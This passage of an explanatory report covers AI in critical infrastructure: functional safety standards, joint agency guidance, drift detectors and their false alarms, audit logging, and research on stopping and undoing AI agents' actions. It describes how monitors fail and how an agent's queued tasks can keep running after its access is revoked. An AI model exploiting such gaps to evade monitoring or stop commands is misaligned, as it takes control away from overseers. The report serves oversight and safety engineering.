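A developer can still try to justify a "not recommended" technique to an assessor, so the entry is not a ban. It also doesn't cover AI outside the safety function, such as the dosing model at the waterworks. But engineers have usually kept AI out of the most critical functions. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not currently use AI where they need high SILs, and that models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy, far below the targets for those levels.

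That comparison mixes two units, because accuracy is measured in errors per decision and a SIL in dangerous failures per hour. The gap between them could be large. For example, a model that makes one decision a second with 99 per cent accuracy makes 36 errors an hour. Even if only one error in a million were dangerous, that would be 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, which is too many for SIL 1. The real figure depends on how many errors matter and whether they occur one after another, and an accuracy score doesn't measure either.

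### Why a safety layer does not replace monitoring

If the AI makes more mistakes, the safety function has to act more often, and each occasion is another chance for it to fail. A rough formula is:

hazardous events per year = demands per year × probability of failure per demand

Suppose the dosing AI lets the treated water become dangerously cloudy once a year, and the shut-off valve fails once in 100 demands. This gives 0.01 hazardous events a year, or one a century. If the river then changes and the model drifts, so that the valve has to close ten times a year, the rate rises to 0.1, or about one a decade, even though the safety function is unchanged. The valve will probably still work all ten times in the first year, and a manager might take this as a sign that the plant is well protected.

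Ten demands a year also break the low-demand assumption behind the figure of 1 in 100. The formula assumes that each demand carries an independent risk of failure, as with a valve that sticks at random. Many safety functions instead fail because of a hidden fault, which disables them until a test or a demand exposes it. If staff test the function once a year, a figure of 1 in 100 corresponds to about two hidden faults a century. With ten demands a year, nearly every such fault would lead to a hazardous event before the next test. If staff then repaired the valve promptly, there would be a little under two events a century, rather than the ten that the formula gives. Because a failure probability per demand can mislead in this way, the standard uses failures per hour for functions that face frequent demands.

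Both estimates depend on the AI and the safety function failing independently. If a muddy flood causes the model to make errors and also clogs the valve, the valve is most likely to fail when the town needs it.

Designers can't assume that the AI will hardly ever go wrong. IEC 61508 does not allow them to claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour for an ordinary control system, about one in 11 years, unless they build that system to the standard too. Lundteigen describes how plants should keep analysing faults in their safety functions after installation and test more often where necessary. Counting how often the function acts would be easy to add and requires no access to the model. However, it gives a warning only after the process has reached a dangerous limit, so it can only supplement drift detection.

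### The newer documents on AI and functional safety

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC cover AI more fully in a technical report, TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted an identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how closely they affect a safety function. The examples in this table come from the invented waterworks.

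| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A model decides when to close the outlet valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A model looks for faults in the outlet sensor |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the system but does not run in it | A model drafts the shut-off program |
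| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | The dosing model changes how often the valve must close |
| D | Outside, and separated so that it has no effect | A model forecasts deliveries of chemicals |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can build class I technology to existing safety standards. For class II they need extra methods, such as further testing, to fill the gaps. For class III the committee knew of no adequate methods when it published the report. It expected deep learning models to fall mostly into class II or III.

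An operator can place a class III model at level D, where ordinary safety standards apply because the model cannot affect the safety function. The dosing AI does not qualify, even though a separate valve protects the town, because the report gives AI that changes the demand rate on a safety system as an example of level C. At levels A to C, the scheme also assumes that a model finishes learning before it enters service. The committee warned that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

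TR 5469 gives information and examples but sets no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes part 1 as requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and for AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed its comment period on 11 April 2026.

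The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. IEC registered part 2, on systems and hardware, for formal approval on 29 May 2026. Part 3, on software, reached the same stage on 1 June, according to IEC. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication as expected in early 2027, so the 2010 edition still applies. The draft of part 1 covers class I technology, and class II if developers also meet TS 22440. The scope of the draft software part, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, also lists class III, so whether the series will cover that class depends on the final texts. If the new edition appears before TS 22440 is complete, it will refer developers of class II systems to unfinished requirements.

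### Why "off" may be unsafe

A safety function or an emergency button needs a definition of "stop". For machinery, the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors at once, so the machine coasts or its brakes bring it to rest.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine slows under control, then cuts it.
- Category 2 also slows the machine under control but leaves the power on, so the machine can hold its position.

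An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A category 0 stop depends on the fewest components, but if it also cut power to the gripper, a robot holding an engine block with an electromagnet would drop it. A category 2 stop would keep hold of the block, but the robot could still move if its controller failed, so a worker shouldn't reach into the cell without further protection. Separate standards cover robots in more detail.

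The categories apply to machines, but stopping other systems can also cause problems. Turning off a cooling pump can overheat a reactor, and turning off traffic signals leaves drivers to work out who goes first at a junction. An AI purchasing agent that loses its login while replacing a supplier may have cancelled the old order without placing the new one.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define in advance the approved ways for a robot to end a task when someone withdraws its permission to act. The robot may be working perfectly at that point, so its usual response to a fault may be wrong. Existing conventions for machine states may already include suitable ways to end the task, but teams should check that they cover every case. Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing permission at random points during tests and comparing the result with the plan. Teams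 should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motor or valve. If a cloud service takes 20 seconds to pass on a stop command, the command will arrive too late to stop an arm movement that takes three seconds.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The guidance from CISA and its partner agencies turns many of these ideas into advice for operators of critical infrastructure. It is voluntary.

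The agencies ask operators to list every AI component and everything that depends on it, and to log inputs and outputs. The AI should have its own identity in those logs, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of a person or another machine. Operators should also record a known good state and thresholds for safe behaviour. The agencies advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. That advice covers closed-loop dosing of the kind used at Hwaseong.

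They also want operators to compare an AI's false alarms with the number of real faults. If a generator is faulty during only one of a model's 1,000 checks, and 1 per cent of the other checks raise false alarms, staff will see about ten false alarms for each real one. They may soon stop treating the alarms as urgent.

The agencies ask for a failsafe that can return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that trigger the change. They also advise operators to add the AI's new kinds of failure, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, to their safety and incident procedures. Large language models, they say, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agencies let each operator choose the thresholds, which is reasonable because plants differ so much, but two waterworks could both follow the advice and have very different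 levels of protection.

Operators should use their contracts to obtain information from vendors. The agencies recommend asking for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and for details of where the vendor hosts its models. A vendor should also tell customers if it finds signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This goes beyond ordinary notices of security flaws, since a model can give a harmful recommendation even when no one has attacked it. Operators should ask whether the product can run on their own premises without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. A small water utility may have little power to insist on any of this if only one company supports its equipment.

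Testing should begin on purpose-built infrastructure, where rough simulations let engineers work quickly. It should then move to more realistic systems, including real controllers connected to a test set-up, and reach the live plant only after enough testing elsewhere. This makes an untested model less likely to harm the public, but a test set-up contains only the faults its builders thought to include.

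### NIST's planned profile

*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced on 7 April that NIST would develop a version of its AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure. The framework is a general guide to managing risks from AI. The new version, called a profile, would help operators choose risk management practices and state their requirements to developers and suppliers.

Several of Sheh and Stanley's examples resemble the layers described above. Robots would have redundant safety systems and predictable fail-safe controllers. Plant monitoring systems would watch for conditions outside the range in which engineers had verified them. AI that optimises a process would reduce its performance gradually in bad conditions and alert its human supervisors. Sheh and Stanley also want the profile to address old equipment, scattered sites and limited resources, which make the joint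 guidance hard to follow in full.

The note sets out aims and invites comments, so operators cannot yet apply it. In June 2026, NIST's project page, *Concept Note*, had the note and a mailing list but no draft of the profile.

### Are the standards too slow or too strict?

Standards and official guidance record what experts agree on. The IEC says its publications express, as nearly as possible, "an international consensus of opinion", and it draws on industrial experience and judgement for its rules about design faults. Those rules may well prevent accidents, but to measure how many, researchers would have to compare similar plants that did and did not follow them. Serious accidents are so rare that this would take many plants and many years.

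Critics have a good case that the process is too slow. If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears in 2027, it will replace one that is 17 years old and predates most industrial use of deep learning. Anton Alexeev, who works on functional safety at the consultancy Gofore, expects the new edition to make some provision for deep-learning algorithms without going into detail. In Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), he suggests that the technology will be ready at about the time an app can reliably identify poisonous mushrooms, and notes that nobody has established how much statistical testing is enough.

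Critics who call the standards too strict also object on safety grounds. Suppose a camera model could detect workers behind a machine, where no conventional sensor reaches, but missed one in 50. If the factory rejected the model because nobody could verify it to the required level, workers there would have no protection.

Level C in TR 5469 includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure would not make the remaining risk unacceptable. The factory could therefore add the camera if it kept its existing guards. But workers who trust the camera may take less care, and managers may feel pressure to remove a guard that slows production.

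Defenders of caution can also point to the history of programmable controllers. Lundteigen recounts that when these arrived in the 1980s, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems because software was hard to verify, its faults could stay hidden for years and people could change it too easily. Industry developed better methods during the 1990s and published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998, and programmable safety systems are now common. The UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology likewise recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), it accepts that developers will need alternative safety arguments because AI does not fit the conventional ones.

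An engineer can write down what a conventional shut-off program should do and check the code against it. Many learned models have no such specification, which TR 5469 lists among the obstacles to verifying them, so better methods may take longer to arrive than they did for programmable controllers. Until they arrive, strictness about the safety function seems justified. Delaying new guidance is harder to defend, because operators are already giving AI control of dosing and incineration, and the 2010 edition gives them almost no advice on a model that is outside the safety function but causes that function to act more often.

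## Technical tests of monitoring, logging and rollback

An operator who follows the official guidance still has to find out whether a model works at a particular plant, whether anyone would notice a fault, and whether staff could restore the old settings in an emergency. Engineers can test most of this in advance. They run the model alongside the old system, release it to a few sites, monitor and log what it does, and practise stopping it and undoing its actions, roughly in that order.

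### Shadow running

In shadow running, a new model runs on live data, but its outputs don't control anything. At the invented waterworks, the model would propose a dose every five minutes while the operators kept setting the actual dose, and engineers would compare the two doses.

Having the model propose doses while an operator still sets them exposes crashes, slow responses and absurd doses without risk to customers. Ordinary disagreements between the model and the operator are harder to interpret. If the model proposes 30 milligrams per litre, the operator doses 40 and the treated water is clear, engineers know that 40 was enough but not whether 30 would have been. They can settle some of these cases by testing both doses on river water in the laboratory.

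Shadow running also leaves out feedback. When a model controls the plant, each dose it sets affects the next readings it receives, so small errors can build up. During a shadow run, the operators' doses keep the water in good condition, and the model never has to recover from its own mistakes.

Some business and cloud software offers a dry run, which checks a command and predicts its effect without carrying it out. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *GoEX* that service providers extend this into a preview that a person approves before an AI agent's change takes effect. A dry run could confirm that a purchase order is valid, but not that the company needs the goods.

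### Staged release

In a staged release, the model takes control at a few sites first, where an error can do limited harm. The length of the trial depends on how rare a fault the operator wants to find. If a fault occurs at random in one action in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 actions is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A plant that sets a dose every five minutes takes 288 actions a day, so it would reach 3,000 actions in about ten and a half days. A trial of 3,000 actions would have only a 26 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 actions. A 95 per cent chance would require about 30,000 actions, or three and a half months.

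The calculation assumes that the actions are independent and that somebody would recognise the fault, but neither assumption is safe. A river changes little in five minutes, so consecutive doses are almost the same decision. Ten dry days provide 3,000 doses but almost no evidence about storms. The operator would learn more by testing at several sites with different water and continuing the trial until the weather changes.

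A fault that is rare at one site can be frequent across many. K-water's system has reached 43 plants. If each plant took 288 actions a day, a fault that affects one action in 1,000 would occur about 12 times a day across all of them. Releasing an update to every site at once also removes the chance to stop the release early, as happened in 2024 when a faulty CrowdStrike security update crashed millions of computers.

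### Three ways to detect drift

Once a model is in service, engineers can look for drift by comparing its inputs with the training data, tracking its errors, or checking it against a physical model of the process.

A common way to compare inputs is the population stability index (PSI). Engineers divide a reading, such as the cloudiness of the river, into ranges. For each range they take the share of new readings, p, and the share of training readings, q:

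PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The monitor adds up the population stability index (PSI) over all the ranges and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.2. Suppose 90 per cent of the training readings came from clear water and 10 per cent from muddy water. If the muddy share rises to 20 per cent, the PSI is about 0.08, too low to trigger an alarm. At 30 per cent it is about 0.27, and the monitor raises an alarm.

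Lowering a drift detector's threshold gives earlier warnings but more false ones, as *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) explains. A fixed threshold is especially hard to choose in factories because their data fluctuate so much in normal operation. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) describes a monitor that first measures how far a plant's data usually depart from a baseline, then flags departures that are large for that plant.

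Comparing inputs can't reveal every kind of drift. Suppose a supplier delivers weaker coagulant. The river readings don't change, so the model proposes its usual dose, which is now too low. To detect this, engineers have to compare the model's outputs with what happened afterwards.

The outcomes needed to check a model's predictions may arrive late. A waterworks can measure the clarity of its treated water fairly soon, but if a model predicts that a pump will fail within 60 days, engineers may have to wait 60 days to find out that it was wrong. If staff replace the pump because of the prediction, they may never learn whether it would have failed. Engineers can watch for unusual predictions while they wait, then compare each outcome with the original prediction. In CISA's example of a maintenance model, the monitor looks for outliers in the model's predictions of equipment downtime.

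Engineers can run physical checks without waiting for a later outcome. A tank that receives 100 cubic metres of water an hour and supplies 80 should gain 20. If its level sensor shows the volume falling, either a sensor is wrong or the tank is leaking, and engineers should doubt any model that uses those readings. If the dosing model sets a dose of 20 litres of coagulant an hour but the storage tank loses only five, the pump is not delivering the dose. These checks don't go out of date as the river changes, but they would not detect a badly chosen dose that the pump delivered correctly.

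### Tests of drift detectors

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets, including electricity and gas-sensor data. The exact timing of drift is unknown in most real data, so they shuffled the records to remove any existing drift and introduced changes at random points. They ran 50 trials for each dataset and type of drift. An alarm counted as correct only if it came within a set number of records after the change.

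The best detector depended on what had changed. One that monitored only the inputs ranked first of the 14 when the researchers suddenly rearranged the input columns, as if a technician had swapped two sensor cables, but its average rank was 13.1 when they changed the correct answers and left the inputs alone. Most detectors also did worse when the change was gradual, as when a pump slowly wears out.

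These rankings can help an engineer choose a detector, but they don't translate into hours of delay at a plant. The benchmark also made the task easier by supplying the true outcome immediately after each prediction. The shuffling removed seasonal patterns, so the detectors never had to distinguish an ordinary spring flood from a lasting change in the river.

Drift detectors look worse when they are compared at the same false-alarm rate. *What Changed?* (2026) tuned several on artificial data, aiming for no false alarms. Page–Hinkley, a long-established method, achieved this only at a setting that missed every drift in one group of tests. ADWIN missed 60 per cent of those drifts, and two other detectors raised false alarms at every setting tried. The paper's own monitor had no misses or false alarms on these data, but it took about half a window to one and a half windows longer to respond,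 or 12 to 36 hours with a one-day window.

The amount of data in each check also affects false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on census income data with no drift. PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on an average of 1.6 days with 200 a day. PSI divides the records into ten ranges, so a batch of 50 leaves about five in each, and chance alone can change those shares considerably. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions without dividing them into ranges, raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 and detected the largest simulated drift up to 90 per cent of the time.

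Singh also reports that a stricter threshold, meant to correct for testing many inputs at once, reduced false alarms. But the detailed results show the same number of false alarms with and without the correction. Testing 14 independent inputs at the ordinary 5 per cent threshold should produce a false alarm on about half of all days, so the supposedly uncorrected runs may already have included the correction.

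Engineers at a waterworks could estimate their own monitor's detection delay by replaying data from a past change, such as a switch of coagulant, and measuring how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm. They cannot get this figure from census records or shuffled sensor data.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a utility checks each of its 50 models every ten minutes, which is 7,200 checks a day. If 1 per cent of the checks raise a false alarm, staff receive 72 false alarms a day, or 504 a week. If one real fault occurs each week and the monitor detects it 95 per cent of the time, only about one alarm in 530 is real.

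At two minutes each, the false alarms would take nearly two and a half hours a day. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one check in 100 to about one in 53,000.

The utility could alert staff only after three alarms in a row from the same model. If false alarms were independent, a false alert would occur about once every 139 days across all 50 models. But the third alarm comes 20 minutes after the first, which is too late for a fault with a process safety time of 12 minutes. False alarms also tend to cluster, since a week of unusual but harmless river water could set off the same monitor at every check.

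Grouping related alarms would help with these clusters. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) distinguishes the first correct drift alarm from repeated alarms within the same time window. A control room could likewise show one open alert for each model, with a count of the alarms, until someone deals with it. Staff would then need a rule for reopening the alert if the condition got worse, or they could miss a real fault among the repeats.

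### What a log should record

When an alarm is real, engineers need to reconstruct what happened. CISA asks for logs of timestamps, inputs and outputs. A useful log also links these to the model version, the approval and the physical result. The table shows a possible entry for one bad dose at the waterworks.

| Field | Example | What it helps an investigator establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:05:00 | The order of events across several systems |
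| Inputs | Cloudiness, flow and temperature, with the status of each sensor | Whether the model received a false reading |
| Model version | Dosing model 3.2, settings file 17 | Which model to load when repeating the calculation |
| Output | 25 milligrams per litre | Whether the error came from the model or from a later step |
| Approval | Automatic, within the limits of 20 to 60 | Who or what allowed the action |
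| Resulting action | Pump command, and the flow that a separate meter measured | Whether the equipment did what the model ordered |

Teams often leave out the last field, or record the command and assume the pump carried it out. Where a person approves actions, the log should also include rejections and how long each decision took. Two hundred approvals at two seconds each would suggest that nobody was reading the proposals. Some laws require operators to keep logs, but a log that satisfies a retention rule can still lack the details an engineer needs.

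A complete log can show that the model received a cloudiness reading of 8 and proposed 25 milligrams, but not why those inputs led to that dose. To investigate, engineers can rerun the saved version of the model on the saved inputs, changing one reading at a time. If the dose jumps when they change the temperature, then temperature mattered in this case, though perhaps not in others.

Outputs from large language models are harder to reproduce, because developers usually build in some randomness and the same request can produce a different answer. An agent may also explain its action, but that explanation needs checking too. CISA considers it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology.

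### Stopping work already in progress

A stop command may take effect later than the person who gives it expects. Hitachi's *5.8.3 Processing when task execution is stopped*, part of a manual for conventional automation software, explains that a task normally stops only when its current step has completed. Exceptions include a step that is waiting for a user to respond. Letting a step finish can prevent a half-written file, but if the step updates 500 customer accounts, all 500 may change before the task stops.

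Revoking an AI agent's access may not stop work it has already queued. Suppose an agent has scheduled ten pump shutdowns for maintenance. An administrator revokes the agent's login, but the scheduling program already holds the ten jobs and runs them under its own login. The operator needs a stop command that reaches those jobs too, as in the title of Gleb Tsipursky's Water Online column, *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* (2026).

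To stop the agent completely, the administrator would first block new tasks and disable any timer or trigger that could restart it. The administrator would then cancel the queue in every connected program and decide whether each running task should finish. Someone must then confirm that the pumps are in the expected state. Stopping an idle agent proves very little, so a realistic test would give the stop command while the agent is busy and its queue is full, then count the actions that still take place.

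### Four targets of rollback

Stopping prevents further changes but leaves the existing ones in place. What an operator has to do next depends on what changed.

| Target | Usual method | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Reload an earlier version | The earlier version may also be out of date |
| Software and settings | Reinstall the old release and its saved settings | Old and new components may not work together |
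| Data | Restore a copy or reverse the changes | Later, legitimate work may disappear |
| The physical world | Take a compensating action | Some effects may be impossible to offset |

These targets depend on one another. Reloading an old dosing model does little good if a settings file still contains the new limits, and a corrected model may relearn the error if engineers retrain it on corrupted data. A hasty software rollback can also make matters worse, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

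The simplest rollback tool for data is a snapshot, a saved copy of an earlier state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested what happens when a person edits a file after an AI agent has changed it. Restoring the whole file removed both the agent's edit and the person's later work. A merge program preserved both people's legitimate text when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a similar test on a small database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row added to it later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so an automatic comparison would have reported a perfect recovery.

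A transaction avoids some of this by grouping changes so that the database accepts either all of them or none. If an agent moves stock from one warehouse record to another and fails halfway, the database cancels both changes. It can do this only until the transaction is complete, or "committed". After that, other people may rely on the new figures, and the company needs another way to correct them.

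Compensating actions offset changes that have already taken effect. In a method known as a saga, each step has its own compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. If a later step fails, the program runs these actions in reverse order. They may not fully restore the starting point. A cancelled flight can still incur a fee, and flushing the pipes after a bad chemical dose can't undo the exposure of customers who have already drunk the water.

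Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring something exactly: the earlier state must be on record in full, whoever restores it must have the authority to do so without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log might meet the first condition, but having one doesn't give anyone permission to write the old values back, and it can't reverse the disclosure of a confidential email that the recipient has already read.

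### Research on undo for AI agents

In early work on undo for language model agents, Patil and colleagues argued in 2024 that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. Their system, GoEX, carries out an agent's action and then lets a person keep or undo it.

For databases, GoEX can hold a transaction open until the person decides whether to keep the changes. This guarantees that they can be undone but slows the system. Alternatively, it can have a language model write an undo command, which lets other users carry on but might fail. GoEX first tries such commands on a small test database. Where undo is impossible, it restricts the agent's access, for example by letting it read emails but not send them. The paper presented a design and gave no success rates.

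Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built and tested a group of agents that repair cloud services and can undo their changes. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it and a third attempts a repair of up to 20 commands. Before the repair starts, the system records the current state. Afterwards it calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score has risen, an undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the most recent, and the repair agent can try something else. The system blocks actions that it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup area instead of deleting it.

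STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in one set of emulated cloud failures, while the best competing agent solved six. When Chen and colleagues limited STRATUS to one attempt per problem, it solved two. With repeated attempts but no undo, it solved three, apparently because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next attempt. Thirteen problems is a small sample, and the agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models would probably do better. But the increase from three to nine with undo is good evidence that undo can help an agent recover from its own mistakes.

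In a second, less convincing set of tests, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but in eight cases it relied on restarting the affected components, which made the artificial faults disappear. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work in real systems, where a wrong setting or broken disk would still be there after a restart.

Several projects in 2026 have tried to make recovery more predictable. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, keep a permanent log of an agent's actions and pair each tool with another that offsets its effects. If a hotel booking fails after the agent has booked a flight, the system retries, then looks for an alternative, and cancels the flight if both fail. Ordinary program code controls the recovery, although a language model may help find alternatives or missing pairs. On complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5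 to 8 times better in both time and language model usage than methods that leave recovery planning to a language model.

However, if RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, by default it treats the tool as having had no side effects. That is reasonable for a tool that looks up the weather, but worrying for one that emails a customer, which may have no compensating action because its effect is permanent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) more safely requires explicit authorisation for any action that can't be compensated for.

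Other designs try to prevent the need for undo. *POLAR* (2026) looks for a way to reverse an action before allowing it, whereas STRATUS relies on a record of its agents' past actions. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) limits repair agents to seven types of action and checks each proposal before it runs. An agent with so few options can do less damage, but it may be unable to fix an unfamiliar fault.

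Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 existing agent tools by how reversible their effects are. They put 333 in the lowest, read-only class. Of the other 203, they placed 115 in the highest class, which covers disclosure to outsiders and other effects that the operator should not expect to reverse. These ratings are drafts. One of the two authors reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help and agreed with only 75. In most of the disagreements, the reviewer chose a higher class. An operator could still use such ratings to decide which actions need approval, but should check them against its own software and permissions.

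*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Even in those, rollback often restores only the agent's internal records. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an agent's context can always be returned to an earlier point, but the outside world can be only partly restored. Restoring one without the other can create new errors. For example, a purchasing agent might repeat an order if a rollback has erased its record of the first one.

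### What simulated systems leave out

Evidence from daily use is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, found that evidence on agent applications came mainly from software repositories and test set-ups, and that only one study examined such applications in production.

Test set-ups usually have fewer people and programs making changes than real companies do. STRATUS allows only one agent to make changes at a time, and Waghmare and Sufi made later edits only before or after a recovery, never during it. In a company, an employee might correct an order while an agent is cancelling it. The outcome would then depend on which change reached the database first.

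Simulated tests can also miss harm that occurs before a successful undo. STRATUS judges a repair by comparing the system before and after. In one of its examples, the severity score starts at 15, climbs to 30 during a bad repair and returns to 15 after the undo. The scores before and after are the same, but customers would have had worse service in the meantime.

These tests usually don't involve people either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs to count how many approval requests a safeguard would have generated. It would have generated 1,904 in 1,209 harmless runs. The replay could not show whether a person would have read those requests carefully or approved them all out of habit.

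An operator can fill some of these gaps with a drill at the real site, using a harmless change and a safe fallback. Suppose the software reloads an old dosing model in 30 seconds, but the engineer on call needs 15 minutes to log in and another five to find the right version. The rollback then takes more than 20 minutes, but a test of the software alone would measure only the 30 seconds. The operator should also run the drill at night with the usual network down, because the fault that makes a rollback necessary may also cut off access to the backup.

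## Experiments with people supervising automation

Researchers need experiments to measure how carefully people check an automated system. They usually put volunteers at a simulator, give some of them an automated aid, make the aid fail at chosen moments and compare the groups. If they choose at random who gets the aid, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the aid.

Experiments define success differently. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding aims for a person who oversees AI. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they notice a bad output and decide whether to override it. Synergy means the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

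### Watching for a rare signal

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why wartime radar operators missed faint echoes. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had servicemen watch a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, with little change after that. The decline disappeared when people watched and rested in alternate half-hours.

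Mackworth made the task as dull as possible, and most control room operators have more to do. But his participants' attention began to decline within an hour, and a plant operator's shift may last 12 hours.

### Errors with and without an aid

An automated aid can monitor instruments without tiring, but people who have one may stop checking the instruments themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), and Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students performed simplified cockpit tasks, tracking a target with a joystick while watching several gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions.

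Each student faced 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. The aid gave no message about six events and a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
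| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Some of these figures follow by subtraction from the ones Skitka reports.)

Students with the automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. Psychologists call the missed events omission errors and the wrong actions commission errors, which together make up automation bias.

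On average, the students guessed that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. They expected it to fail more often than it did and still didn't check enough, so blind faith doesn't explain these errors. Simply warning operators that a model makes mistakes may therefore achieve little.

A person can make a commission error without checking the other instruments, after checking them and dismissing what they show, or after looking straight at a reading without taking it in. Moving the relevant gauge next to the AI's advice would help with the first problem but might not help with the other two.

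The students still scored higher overall with the aid than without it. But if the aid had carried out its own instructions, it would have been right on 88 events, almost exactly the score of the students who used it. The students corrected the aid on between five and six events but made mistakes on about five that it got right. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI. An operator who checks a model that is usually better than they are may therefore reduce its average performance, although checking could still be worthwhile if it prevents the worst errors.

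### How reliable an aid has to be

Skitka's figures also give a rough break-even point. The aid added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it got right and cost about 0.52 for each event it got wrong. If it gets a share f of events wrong, its benefit disappears when:

0.13 × (1 − f) = 0.52 × f

This makes f about 0.2, so the aid would have to be right about 80 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that people would rely on a worse aid just as much, but they would probably trust it less, which would lower the break-even point.

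*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined results from 20 studies and found that people generally did worse with an aid than without one when the aid was less than about 70 per cent reliable. A more recent experiment with 36 students, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, found no clear harm from an unreliable aid, but no benefit either. A highly reliable aid improved accuracy, but only when the task was difficult.

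The 70 per cent figure is a poor standard for operators buying AI, because it averages over very different tasks and counts every error equally. A dosing model could be right 99 per cent of the time and still be wrong throughout the one flood of the year. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment on steering ships clear of one another, the researchers made the aid err more often on harder problems, which they considered highly plausible for imperfect automation in the real world. This pattern makes oversight harder, because people are least able to spot mistakes on problems they find hard themselves.

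### What people lose as automation does more

The degree of automation is how much of a job automation takes over. It may only gather or analyse information, or it may also recommend an action or carry it out. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation. With more automation, people had less work and performed better while everything worked normally, but they knew less about what was going on and coped worse when the automation failed.

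The losses were most likely when automation selected actions as well as analysing information. An AI can do this even in advisory mode. For example, if it recommends a dose of 25 milligrams instead of only highlighting an odd reading, the operator no longer has to work out the dose.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 undergraduates on simulated air traffic control. For half, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the participants decided which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the software found and resolved these conflicts itself. Both versions missed six of 30 conflicts, which participants had to handle unaided.

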